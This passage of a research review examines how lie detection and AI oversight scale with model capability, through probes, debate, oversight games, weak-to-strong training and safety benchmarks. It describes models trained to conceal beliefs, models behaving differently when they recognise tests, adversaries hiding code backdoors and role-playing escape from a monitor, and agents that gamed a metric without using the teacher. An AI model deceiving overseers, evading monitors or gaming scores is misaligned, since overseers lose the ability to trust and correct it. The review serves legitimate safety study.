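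Hollinsworth and colleagues take their results as evidence that oversight with internal probes can keep pace as models become more capable. Their test scales oversight with capability in one respect, because each probe reads the model it oversees and so has richer material as models grow. But the simulated cheap labeller prefers an unflagged lie 73% of the time whether the liar has 1 billion parameters or 405 billion. A real labeller would probably be fooled more often by the larger model. The drop from 34% to 14% therefore supports their conclusion only if labellers don't become easier to fool and the probe's training data covers the task.

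### Prompted lies and trained lies

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute ran a larger comparison of detectors on 31 open models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters. They chose trivia questions that each model could answer correctly, then added one of 64 instructions that encouraged lying or one of 64 that encouraged honesty.

They compared four detectors:

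- a judge model that reads the written reasoning and the answer
- the Apollo probe, which reads the model's internal activity during the answer
- the Did-You-Lie probe, which reads that activity as the model replies to the question "did you lie?"
- a classifier that looks for patterns in how the model answers 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions afterwards.

The researchers scored detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly identified. Random guessing scores 0.5. All four detectors tended to score higher on more capable models, with rank correlations between capability and balanced accuracy ranging from 0.41 to 0.71.

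The researchers then trained 13 models to hide something. One was trained to do badly on maths questions in English, and another to treat its user as a woman but deny knowing the user's gender. On these models, the Apollo probe's median balanced accuracy was 0.52, compared with 0.85 on prompted lies from the models they were built on. The Did-You-Lie probe fell from 0.81 to 0.65, and the unrelated-questions classifier from 0.85 to 0.50. At a balanced accuracy of 0.52, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of honest answers catches only 5% of lies.

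Part of the Apollo probe's drop came from its threshold, which the researchers had set using ordinary conversations. The chance that the probe rates a random lie above a random honest answer fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, which is still better than chance performance of 0.5. The judge reached 0.82, but it could read the written reasoning, and the researchers had kept only runs in which that reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

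Prompted lies may be easy to detect because the instruction to lie is in the model's context when it answers. A detector can score well by recognising the instruction's effects, such as the model playing a role, without recognising lies in general. More capable models also follow such instructions more consistently, so these effects may become easier to detect as capability increases. That could produce the positive trend across the 31 models even if other kinds of lies were becoming harder to detect.

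A further experiment supports part of this explanation. The researchers gave untrained models the secret about the user's gender as a written instruction. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier scored near chance even then, so they struggled with this kind of lie whether or not training had produced it. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version and did worse only on the trained one. Trivia lies were an easy test for all three detectors, though for different reasons.

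In a matched version of the test, more capable models would conceal beliefs that are correspondingly harder to find. Nobody knows how detection would scale with capability in such a test, because all 13 trained models come from two similar Qwen models of the same size.

Building a deception test is difficult because researchers have to show that a model believes the opposite of what it says. A model trained to deny a fact may simply have learned the denial. Cooney and colleagues checked by asking for French translations in which the grammar depends on the speaker's gender, and their models used the hidden belief in 60% to 78% of such cases on average. But finding a concealed belief is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers have the most trouble labeling the best-hidden lies, which are especially important for testing highly capable models.

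### Task difficulty and model size together

Most of the tests so far give models a motive to lie. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2025) instead asked 16 models plain logic questions of varying difficulty. Each question lists who can contact whom, in random order, and asks whether one person can reach another through the chain. The chain is complete in the linked version and missing one link in the broken version. The number of people, n, ranges from 3 to 80.

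The researchers follow a broken question with one about a chain half as long that crosses the same gap. Their behaviour score is the probability that the model gets the long question wrong and the short one right, which they interpret as the model saying something it believes to be false. An intention score compares accuracy on linked and broken questions. If a model is right on 90% of linked questions and 30% of broken ones, the score is ln(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1, which means the model tends to invent links. The researchers also ask every question in reverse to cancel any preference for the word "yes".

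Both scores generally rose with difficulty. The behaviour appeared at n = 5 in weaker models such as phi-4 and at n = 20 in stronger ones such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. At n = 10, GPT-4o had a behaviour score of 0.28 and o4-mini had zero. A fixed test with ten people therefore favours the stronger models. If the tester raises n until the task becomes hard for each model, most of them show the same inconsistency. But o4-mini stayed close to zero even at n = 80, so testing it this way would require longer chains.

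Averaged over all difficulties, both scores fell with model size, but the fits were weak (R² of 0.34 and 0.36) and covered only eight open models, too few to rule out chance. The averages also use the same range of n for every model, so more of the questions are easy for a larger model. Its average could fall even if it behaved exactly like a small model when each was at the limit of its ability. GPT-4.1 had a higher intention score than the older GPT-4o, so newer models weren't always better.

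These scores probably do not measure deception. A model that overlooks one missing link in a list of 40 names will answer that the chain is complete, then identify the gap when asked a shorter question. It would score high on both measures without giving an answer it believed false at the time. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that neither score is enough alone, but argue that high values on both are strong evidence of deception. Careless reading with a bias towards complete chains predicts the same result. The experiment is better evidence that inconsistency depends on how difficult a question is relative to the model's ability, and any matched test of lying would need to control for this relative difficulty.

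### Models that recognise a deception test

As models get better at recognising tests, their measured lie rates can fall even if they lie just as often in real use. Suppose a model lies in 30% of cases when it thinks the situation is real and 5% when it suspects a test. An older version that recognises 10% of tests would have a measured lie rate of 27.5%, while a newer version that recognises 70% would have a measured rate of 12.5%.

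MASK itself is partly recognisable as a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* searched inside six open models for a direction that separates "you are talking to a real user" from "you are talking to an AI evaluator". In every model, at the best layer, that direction also helped to separate MASK prompts from real conversations, though differences in style between the two sets of prompts may explain some of the separation. At least 93.9% of each model's responses to MASK prompts contained no sign of suspicion, and the internal signal barely predicted which responses would contain one.

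A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily change its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities, so a model can be strong in one and weak in another. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites an experiment in which adding or removing thoughts about evaluation in a model's reasoning changed how often it took covert actions. It also cites 2026 work suggesting that knowledge about evaluations learned in training can make a model behave more safely even when it never mentions being tested. A correction based on how often models recognise tests could therefore be too large for one model and too small for another.

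Making a test harder can also make it easier for a model to recognise as a test. Stronger pressure or a more elaborate secret may look more artificial, which is one possible reason Opus 5 refused more often when Xu and colleagues combined inducements. A better matched test would also use scenarios that each model finds equally hard to tell from real use, so more capable models would need more realistic scenarios.

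Testers can also use access to a model's internals. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes work by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. Outside testers often lack that access. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being evaluated so often that the evaluator considered its own tests unreliable.

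## Oversight success when the overseer is weaker

In the lie-detector training experiments, the simulated labeller fell for an unflagged lie equally often whether the liar was a small model or a very large one. Real overseers, however, have to supervise models that get better at fooling them. Methods that let a weaker party supervise a more capable one are usually called scalable oversight. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how both sides change by having language models play games in which an overseer, the Guard, faces an opponent, the Houdini, that tries to get away with something.

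### Two ratings for each model

The experiments used 14 models, from Llama 3.2 3B to an early 2025 version of ChatGPT-4o. In each game, Engels and colleagues paired the models with one another and fitted two Elo ratings to each model, one as overseer and one as adversary, because a model can be good at hiding a flaw in a program and bad at finding one. The standard Elo formula gives the overseer's chance of winning from the difference between its rating and the adversary's. An overseer rated 400 points below the adversary has about a 9% chance of winning.

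The next step relates these game ratings to general ability, for which the researchers used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. They expected three phases. Below some level of general ability, g₁, a model can't play the game at all, and its game rating is flat. Between g₁ and a higher level, g₂, the rating rises in a straight line. Above g₂ the model already plays as well as the game allows, so the rating is flat again. In the rising phase,

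E = E₁ + α(g − g₁),

where g is general ability, E₁ is the rating at the bottom and α is the slope. A slope of 1.5 means that each extra point of general ability adds 1.5 points of skill at the game.

A simple counting game showed all three phases. Players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The models wrote programs to play it, and their ratings levelled off once they found the winning strategy. For the oversight games, the researchers used a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters to decide whether to include the flat phases.

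### Four games with different slopes

In the party game Mafia, five villagers act as the overseers and try to work out which other player is secretly the Mafia. The Mafia eliminates someone each night, and the players vote out a suspect each day. Both sides' ratings rose with general ability, but the villagers' rose faster, so more capable models improved more at detecting deception than at deceiving.

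In Debate, two models (the adversaries) argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and a judge (the overseer) picks the winner. More capable judges did better, while the debaters' ratings stayed flat as their capability increased. Engels and colleagues expected this because the debaters work against each other, so extra persuasiveness helps the true answer as well as the false one. The pattern was similar on three of the four sets of questions, but on the fourth, BoolQ, performance was mostly flat for both judges and debaters.

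In Backdoor Code, the adversary tries to hide a flaw in a working program. The adversary wins if the altered program passes its original tests, gives a wrong answer on one input that the adversary chooses, and avoids the overseer's suspicion. Overseers started with an advantage, but their ratings barely rose with general ability, while adversaries' ratings rose steeply.

The adversaries' steep slope comes from programming skill. More capable adversaries produced working backdoors more often, but those backdoors were no harder to detect. Suppose an overseer misses half of all working backdoors. An adversary that goes from producing one in 30% of attempts to producing one in 90% raises its win rate from 15% to 45%, but better programming alone can never raise it past 50%. Web agents that fell for an attacker's instructions but couldn't carry them out had the same kind of low failure rate, which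 rises with competence and then levels off. The rules count only missed backdoors, so an overseer that flagged every program would never lose.

Wargames is a role-play about a fictional AI company. One model plays an AI that tries to gain trust and escape, another plays its monitor, and a third, always Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrates events and decides after five rounds whether the AI escaped. Monitors did better as their general ability increased, but adversaries mostly didn't, perhaps because adversaries of every ability used similar strategies. This result is somewhat fragile, since a blog post on the paper's first version, also titled *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, reports that adversaries improved too, though more slowly than monitors.

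### One pair of models, three verdicts

Suppose an overseer and the model it oversees start with equal ratings at some task, so the overseer wins half the time. Both then gain 200 points of general ability. Each of those points adds 1 point to the overseer's task rating and 1.5 points to the model's, so the overseer's rating rises by 200 and the model's by 300.

| Overseer | Adversary | Overseer's lead | Overseer wins |
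|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 0 | 50% |
| New | Old | 200 | 76% |
| New | New | −100 | 36% |
| Old | New | −300 | 15% |

The 76% comes from a fixed test, so it can be used to track whether the overseer has improved. A firm that sells monitoring software would get this kind of figure by running each new version on the same saved attacks.

If the company upgrades its overseer whenever it upgrades its model, the 36% figure measures oversight as the company actually practices it. This is a matched metric because both the overseer and the model have become more capable. Oversight has become less reliable even though the overseer has improved.

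The 15% figure applies if the overseer stops improving. This is the case for human reviewers who work without AI help, and for an old monitor that a company keeps because it doesn't yet trust its newer models to do the job.

If the slopes were swapped to favour the overseer, so that it gained 1.5 points and the adversary 1, the three results would be 85%, 64% and 24%. The new overseer would still do better against the old adversary, and the old overseer would still do worse against the new one. Only the matched result would change direction, from a fall to a rise, so only that result shows which side gains more from general ability.

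With the original slopes, the overseer needs 300 points of general growth to stay level with an adversary that gains 200. A company could keep the win rate at 50% only by using an overseer that had become more capable than the model it oversees.

### Chains of overseers

One way to supervise a much stronger model is to work up to it in steps, which Engels and colleagues call nested scalable oversight. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, and if that succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

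Whether extra steps help depends on how much the task favours the overseer. Suppose both slopes are 1 and the final adversary is 400 points more capable than the first overseer. If the task gives overseers a 400-point advantage at equal ability, oversight in a single step succeeds 50% of the time. With an intermediate model halfway between them in capability, the overseer has a 200-point lead at each of two steps, so each step succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. A third step lowers the overall success rate to 56%. If the task gives overseers no advantage, one step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps only 6%.

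The researchers applied this method to their four games, using their fitted slopes and the best number of steps for each game. The last column gives the estimated success when the final adversary's general rating is 400 points above the first overseer's.

| Game | Overseer's rating as general ability rises | Adversary's rating as general ability rises | Nested success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
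| Mafia | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

Debate leads the other games mostly because of its rules. A judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, while random players almost never win the other games. The judge in Debate was right 51.7% of the time, which is barely better than guessing.

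Wargames has the lowest success rate even though its slopes favour the overseer, because success also depends on the starting ratings. The best result was 9.4%, and one step was among the options, so a single step succeeds at most 9.4% of the time. This means the adversary starts at least 390 rating points ahead. Favourable slopes would help an overseer catch up as models improve, but they don't make it safe to rely on one now.

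All four figures are extrapolations. The general ratings of the tested models run from 1103 to 1377, so no two are more than 274 points apart. The estimates extend the fitted lines to a 400-point gap and assume that no model's skill levels off. That assumption is doubtful for Backdoor Code, where the adversaries' gains should slow once nearly all of their backdoors work.

Engels and colleagues list several other limits. They tested only single steps, and errors could compound in a real chain if one step depends on another. They used prompts to instruct the adversaries to deceive, because many of the models were proprietary and couldn't be retrained. Debaters might collude against the judge, the backdoors were simpler than real attacks, and role-playing an escape is very different from carrying one out. They also call Chatbot Arena ratings an imperfect measure of general ability.

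They nevertheless hope that more realistic games will lead to estimates of the real risk of losing control of an AI system. Even a high success rate may not be enough to keep control, because a company would have to repeat the process. If each round of oversight fails 1% of the time and a company needs one round a month, the chance of no failures falls to 50% after 69 months.

### Help from a stronger model

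*FormalJudge* (2026) supports the idea that a fixed overseer does worse as the model it oversees grows. It tested Qwen2.5 models of four sizes as judges of agents of the same four sizes, using 200 deceptive and 200 honest records for each agent size. The judges' accuracy fell substantially as the agents grew, and small judges did worse than large ones. Asking the judges to reason step by step didn't consistently help. A method that added formal verification, in which a program checks claims against explicit rules, stayed above 90% accuracy for agents of every size. An overseer's capability matters less if a reliable tool can do the hard part of the check.

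The tool can also be another strong model. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model propose an answer to a programming or logic problem and a second copy criticise it. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. Hearing the critic helped in three of five pairings, where the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers than when it heard only the proposer's defence. Debate had no effect in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge tended to summarise the critic's claims without checking them.

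A large capability gap can help a weak overseer if some of the stronger side's ability works in the overseer's favour. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the logic problems alone and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%, yet this pairing was among those that benefited. Elasky and colleagues tested only five pairings, so they present their explanation as a hypothesis. They also couldn't fully separate the critic's advantage over the judge from other differences in capability.

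Further rounds of argument added nothing in their experiments. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found them more useful when debate was used to train models. Training with a deliberately weakened judge that heard an answer, a criticism and a rebuttal led to nearly the same final accuracy as training with the standard judge that heard only the answer and the criticism. So more rounds may partly make up for a weak judge during training, even if they add little when a judge assesses finished answers.

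People may benefit from debate more than weak models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) showed people debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about unfamiliar scientific developments. They had about half the judges start with a false belief about the topic. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but did not improve when they questioned a single model that argued for one answer. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance.

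The 57.6% accuracy is a real gain for people who started below chance, but they were still wrong 42.4% of the time. With weighted voting in groups, people's accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Groups of AI judges showed no significant gain, even with more members. These results suggest that experiments using weak models in place of human judges may underestimate how much debate helps people.

### Holding the violation rate fixed

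Another approach sets an acceptable failure rate in advance and makes the agent more cautious until it meets that rate. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, have a strong agent propose several actions, always including a safe default such as doing nothing. Weaker overseers score each action, and the system adds up how far their scores differ from those for the default. It then picks the action with the highest value of

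U − λΔ,

where U is the agent's own score for the action, Δ is the total difference in the overseers' scores and λ is the level of caution. After each action, the system updates λ by adding η(ℓ − α). Here ℓ is 1 if the action broke a rule and 0 if it didn't, α is the target violation rate and η sets the size of the adjustment.

With a 5% target and η = 0.1, each violation raises λ by 0.095 and each safe action lowers it by 0.005. Nineteen safe actions cancel one violation, so λ stabilizes when one action in 20 breaks a rule. In tests on programming tasks, weaker overseers constrained a stronger agent with hostile aims, and the violation rates closely matched the targets.

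The failure rate stays the same here by design, so it can't show whether the overseers are still overseeing the agent effectively. If they struggle with a more capable agent, λ rises and the agent chooses the safe default more often, which makes it less useful. A tester would have to report that loss of usefulness alongside the violation rate. The method also needs someone to check whether each action broke a rule. A violation that nobody notices counts as a safe action and makes the system less cautious, so the guarantee is weakest against an agent that hides what it does.

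### Performance gap recovered

A relative measure of oversight existed before these games. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) measured how much of its ability a strong model retains when trained on a weak model's labels. The weak model stands in for humans who have to train a system more capable than they are.

The experiment has three parts. The researchers train a weak model on correct answers and record its accuracy. They then train a strong model on the weak model's answers, mistakes included. Finally, they train another copy of the strong model on correct answers, to see how well it can do with perfect supervision. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

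PGR = (strong model with weak labels − weak model) / (strong model with correct labels − weak model).

If the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 80% when trained on correct labels and 70% when trained on the weak model's labels, the PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the strong model did no better than the weak model, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as with correct labels.

Burns and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family and found that strong models nearly always outperformed their teachers, by a margin that depended on the task. On 22 sets of language questions, the PGR exceeded 0.2 even when the strong model was much larger than its teacher, and it rose as the strong model grew. On chess puzzles, it fell as the strong model grew. On predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to how developers actually train chatbots, it was usually about 0.1.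 The trend with capability therefore differs between tasks, as it does in the oversight games.

Using a series of intermediate models, each training a slightly larger one, helped in chess but gave only small gains on the language questions and none on chatbot preferences. For language questions, adding a training term that rewards the strong model for confidence in its own answers when they differ from the teacher's worked better. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this term raised the PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8.

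PGR can rise even as the accuracy lost to weak supervision grows. In the example above, weak labels lowered the strong model's accuracy by 10 points. Suppose a newer strong model scores 90% with correct labels and 78% with labels from the same weak teacher. Its PGR is 0.6, up from 0.5, but weak labels now lower its accuracy by 12 points. Someone who wants to know whether training methods are improving might prefer the PGR, while someone who has to rely on the model's answers would care more about the 12-point drop.

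PGR is also unstable when the weak and strong models score close together, because its denominator is then small. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), for example, the weak model scored 11.4% on 500 mathematics problems, and the strong model scored 19.6% when trained on correct labels. On a test that size, chance typically shifts a score near 15% by about 1.6 points, and such a shift in the student's score alone would change the PGR by about 0.2.

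EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, repeated the experiment with a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher and an 8-billion-parameter student. The student beat its teacher on all 21 question sets that were hard enough to be informative. Attempts to raise the PGR further mostly failed. Even the confidence term showed only weak signs of a benefit, although Burns and colleagues had found it less useful for models of this size. EleutherAI concluded that developers would still need some reliable source of correct answers to check that a model had generalised as they hoped.

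*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also concludes, from theory, that the main limits come from the weak teacher and the training objective, and that too much training makes the student copy the teacher's errors. Burns and colleagues had already seen this when the gap between the models was large. The student's accuracy rose at first, then fell before the end of the first pass through the data.

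The highest published PGR came from work that optimised for the metric itself. For *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a chatbot preference task and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked on the problem for five days and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. But the one method the researchers tried with Anthropic's production training system, on Claude Sonnet 4, gave no statistically significant improvement.

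Some agents also scored well without using the teacher. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct and had the strong model choose it. Another ran the programs it was supposed to assess and read off the results. Wen and colleagues caught and disqualified these entries, and they warn that limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limits were very strict. The 0.97 result is strong evidence that agents can find good methods for a particular pair of small models, but much weaker evidence that people could supervise a superhuman system.

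The original experiment also leaves out important features of that problem. The strong model has no reason to deceive its teacher. Burns and colleagues add that future models may imitate human errors more easily than today's strong models imitate the errors of weak ones. Today's models have also seen plenty of human-level work in training, which may make their knowledge easier to elicit than superhuman knowledge would be.

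### Monitors that waste the evidence they have

The oversight games and PGR both treat a weak overseer as one that lacks capability. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, argues that AI monitors often fail for other reasons. (*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a 2026 paper on oversight of AI research, uses the same term for the difference between the oversight a research process needs and the oversight it gets.)

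Xu's monitors watch a service with many customers. When a customer asks for a personal detail and the assistant states one, the monitor decides whether it came from another customer's records. This can be impossible to tell from one conversation. For example, if the assistant gives a plausible street address, nothing in the text shows whose address it is.

The best possible score depends on how different leaks look from normal replies. Let P₀ be the probability distribution of normal conversations and P₁ that of leaks. A monitor approves some set A of conversations, so its balanced accuracy is

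½ + ½(P₀(A) − P₁(A)).

The largest possible value of P₀(A) − P₁(A) is the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions. TV is 0 if leaks look exactly like normal replies and 1 if the two never overlap. No monitor, however capable, can score above ½ + ½TV. Xu defines the oversight gap as how far the monitor falls short of this bound.

To control TV, Xu built conversations around 40 kinds of personal detail, each with four interchangeable values. When a coin flip decides which value belongs to the customer and which to someone else, leaks and normal replies look alike and TV is 0. Xu then made some leaks obvious by using the wrong kind of value, such as a blood type for a delivery address. When every leak is obvious in this way, TV is 1, and a program of about 20 lines catches them all with no false alarms.

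Nine language models averaged only 60.9% on these obvious leaks. The best scored 70%, and the shortfalls ranged from 30 to 49 percentage points. The rank correlation between capability and shortfall was 0.15 (p = 0.71), so Xu detected no trend with capability.

Xu then added an instruction to check whether the value was the right kind for the request. Across the seven models tested with and without the instruction, it raised average accuracy from 58.9% to 83.8%, closing 61% of the gap. When TV was 0, accuracy stayed near 50% with the instruction, as the bound requires. The models could apply the check but mostly hadn't done so unprompted.

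To detect leaks that look normal, a monitor needs both more evidence and a rule for interpreting it. Xu reran each request with different data in the other customer's records. If the answer changed, it must have depended on that data. Monitors scored 90.0% when they saw both runs and had a rule for comparing them, and 65.8% when they saw both runs without the rule. When Xu asked them to imagine the second run, they stayed at chance. A more capable monitor that saw only one conversation would do no better, so making the overseer as capable as the model can't fix this kind of failure.

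The remedy works better for some models than for others. In a similar test for sycophancy, where a model agrees with whatever opinion the user expresses, accuracy with both runs and a rule ranged from 50% to 100% across models. GPT-4o scored 89% with the rule and 99% without it.

### What nine models can show

Nine models are too few to rule out an effect of capability. A rank correlation among nine models has to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant, and the 95% confidence interval around Xu's correlation of 0.15 runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.75. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study this size would detect it only about one time in five. Xu acknowledges that the data are compatible with moderate effects.

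Another limit is that the models tested, which range from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are well behind the best models of late 2026. The ranking could also depend on the wording of the instructions, because the added check raised average accuracy by 25 points, more than the 19-point gap between the best and worst models without it.

The evidence that instructions matter is much stronger than the evidence that capability doesn't, because Xu changed the instructions while keeping the models the same. But even with the new instructions, the models fell 16.2 points short of the bound, and Xu says capability could explain some of that gap. Capability could also explain some of the shortfall that the new instructions removed, because working out what to check is arguably a capability, and a stronger model might do it without being told.

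Xu's own corrections are another reason to be cautious about small comparisons. Two leading models had approved an earlier version of the benchmark, but a simple statistical test then showed that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs. Monitors could exploit that pattern without understanding the task. Fixing it overturned three findings. The experiment with the added instruction overturned a fourth, that the shortfall didn't depend on capability at all.

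Xu also does not test the other half of the capability-gap account, because the leaks come from a faulty system and not from an adversary that becomes better at hiding them. The study provides evidence only about the overseer's slope, and suggests that it may be shallow when nobody has told the overseer what to look for. Researchers could test this by replaying Backdoor Code, where the overseer's slope was nearly flat, and giving the overseers specific instructions on what to check. If the slope became steeper, a better procedure could fix part of what looks like a capability gap.

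## Separating safety gains from general capability gains

When a new model scores better than its predecessor on a safety benchmark, the cause may be the developer's safety work or simply greater general capability, and most benchmarks don't show which. A new monitor, for example, may catch more leaks than an old one because someone told it what to check or because it is a smarter model. The AI safety researchers Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika argued that safety research should aim to improve safety beyond what capability gains bring by default. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which they later co-wrote, checks a wide range of safety benchmarks for this ambiguity. Its title refers to presenting capability gains as safety gains.

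### From a table of scores to a correlation

Ren and colleagues measured how closely safety scores correlate with general capability. They began with a benchmark matrix, which has a row for each model and a column for its scores on each of 12 capability tests, such as mathematics problems, medical exam questions and common-sense puzzles. They rescaled every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 so that tests with widely spread scores wouldn't count for more than the others.

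The next step turns each row into one number. A plain average would do, but Ren and colleagues used the first principal component, which is the set of weights that spreads the models out as much as possible. A model's capability score is

w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + w₁₂b₁₂,

where each b is the model's rescaled result on a test and each w is that test's weight. Among 26 chat models, this one number captured 70.8% of the variation in the table. Scores ran from −7.56 for a Qwen1.5 model with half a billion parameters to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

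Finally, Ren and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between models' capability scores and their scores on each safety benchmark, after reversing any scale on which a higher number meant a less safe model. They write correlations as percentages, so 40% means 0.4, and they count anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%, and the 12 capability tests correlated with each other at 67.5% on average.

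They repeated the analysis on 27 base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no training as chat assistants.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% | 70.3% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% | 69.7% |
| ANLI | Reasons correctly about sentences chosen to fool older models | 81.5% | 74.5% |
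| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −65.6% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists the attack | −31.4% | −79.2% |
| TAP jailbreaks | Resists the attack | −42.8% | −78.7% |
| GCG jailbreaks | Resists the attack | −28.4% | −61.5% |
| WMDP | Lacks knowledge useful for building weapons | −88.6% | −90.6% |

"Safetywashing" found that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks it examined correlated strongly with general capability. ETHICS was one of these, which is unsurprising because it tests knowledge of what people consider wrong. However, the more capable models were also more sycophantic, so behaviour can get worse as capability improves.

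Ren and colleagues' "low" group includes negative correlations like this one. These benchmarks are hard to misuse because a developer can't present a capability gain as a safety gain if it worsens the safety score. But a strongly negative correlation also means that more capable models tend to do worse on that measure of safety, which is a concern.

Researchers classify both ANLI and jailbreak tests as "adversarial robustness", yet ANLI scores had an 81.5% correlation with capability, while scores on all three jailbreak tests correlated negatively with it. Ren and colleagues conclude that a benchmark's subject doesn't reliably show what it measures, so researchers have to check each one. The jailbreak correlations are uncertain because, with 26 models, a correlation must be at least about 39% in either direction to be statistically significant, and only TAP's is.

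### Two ways to score calibration

Calibration is the clearest case, because simple algebra explains why one measure follows capability and another doesn't. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Suppose a model gives answers with confidence c, and a share a of them are right. The Brier score counts each answer as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and averages the squared difference between that number and c:

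a(1 − c)² + (1 − a)c² = (a − c)² + a(1 − a).

The first term on the right is the squared calibration error. Averaging it over all levels of confidence and taking the square root gives the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error. The second term, called refinement, depends only on how often the model is right. Once accuracy is above 50%, this term shrinks as accuracy rises.

Suppose one model gets 60% of its answers right and always reports 60% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score of 0.24 comes entirely from the refinement term. A second model gets 90% right and always reports 99% confidence. It is overconfident, with an RMS calibration error of 0.09, but its Brier score is about 0.10. Lower is better on both measures, so the second model has a much better Brier score despite its worse calibration.

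Real models showed the same pattern. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, chat models' Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with their accuracy, while RMS calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%. Among image classifiers, the correlations were 98.5% and 15.2%. A developer who compares a small model with a large one by Brier score will mostly learn which is more accurate. RMS calibration error can reveal changes that don't show up in accuracy. For instance, it was 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in base models.

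The separation isn't always this clear. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, the correlation with general capability for RMS calibration error was 47.9%, above Ren and colleagues' threshold for a low correlation. It fell to −7.0% after they tuned each model's temperature, a setting that makes its confidence more or less extreme.

Removing accuracy from a metric also removes something users care about. The first model in the example has no calibration error, but it is equally confident in every answer, so its confidence never helps a user decide which answers to trust. Developers would want to report accuracy next to calibration error. In MASK, the honesty benchmark, dividing the number of lies by the number of questions on which the model has a belief would similarly remove the effect of knowing more.

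### Whether a rising score shows distinct progress

The case against capability-correlated benchmarks can be written as a short argument:

1. A higher score shows distinct safety progress only if capability alone would not have raised it.
2. Capability alone raises the scores on many safety benchmarks.
3. So higher scores on those benchmarks don't show distinct safety progress.

The first premise is too strict, because a score can rise by more than capability explains. Suppose the trend across models predicts that a new model will score 70% on TruthfulQA and it scores 85%. Capability accounts for the rise to 70% but not for the last 15 points, so a gain should be compared with the gain that capability predicts. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, reports that fine-tuning aimed at safety reduced vulnerability substantially more than general capability gains would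 predict.

A correlation doesn't show how much a benchmark's scores rise with capability. If the most capable model in a group scores 52%, the least capable scores 50% and the rest fall in order between them, the rank correlation is 100%. But a developer who reaches 80% has clearly done something other than make the model smarter. The commenter nostalgebraist raised a version of this point under *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a blog post by four of the researchers, and suggested looking at the size of that rise. One of the four, adamk, agreed that a benchmark whose scores barely vary between models is usually harder to misuse, even if its correlation with capability is high.

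Meeting the condition in the first premise is also not enough to show progress, because training on a benchmark's own prompts can raise the score without improving capability or safety.

The second premise is a causal claim, but a correlation across models may have another cause. Another commenter, shash42, pointed out that more capable models tend to be newer and may have had more safety work, which could produce the correlation. adamk accepted that the correlations are not causal or intrinsic to a benchmark. They depend on which models and capability tests the researchers choose, and adamk did not expect all of them to persist in more capable models.

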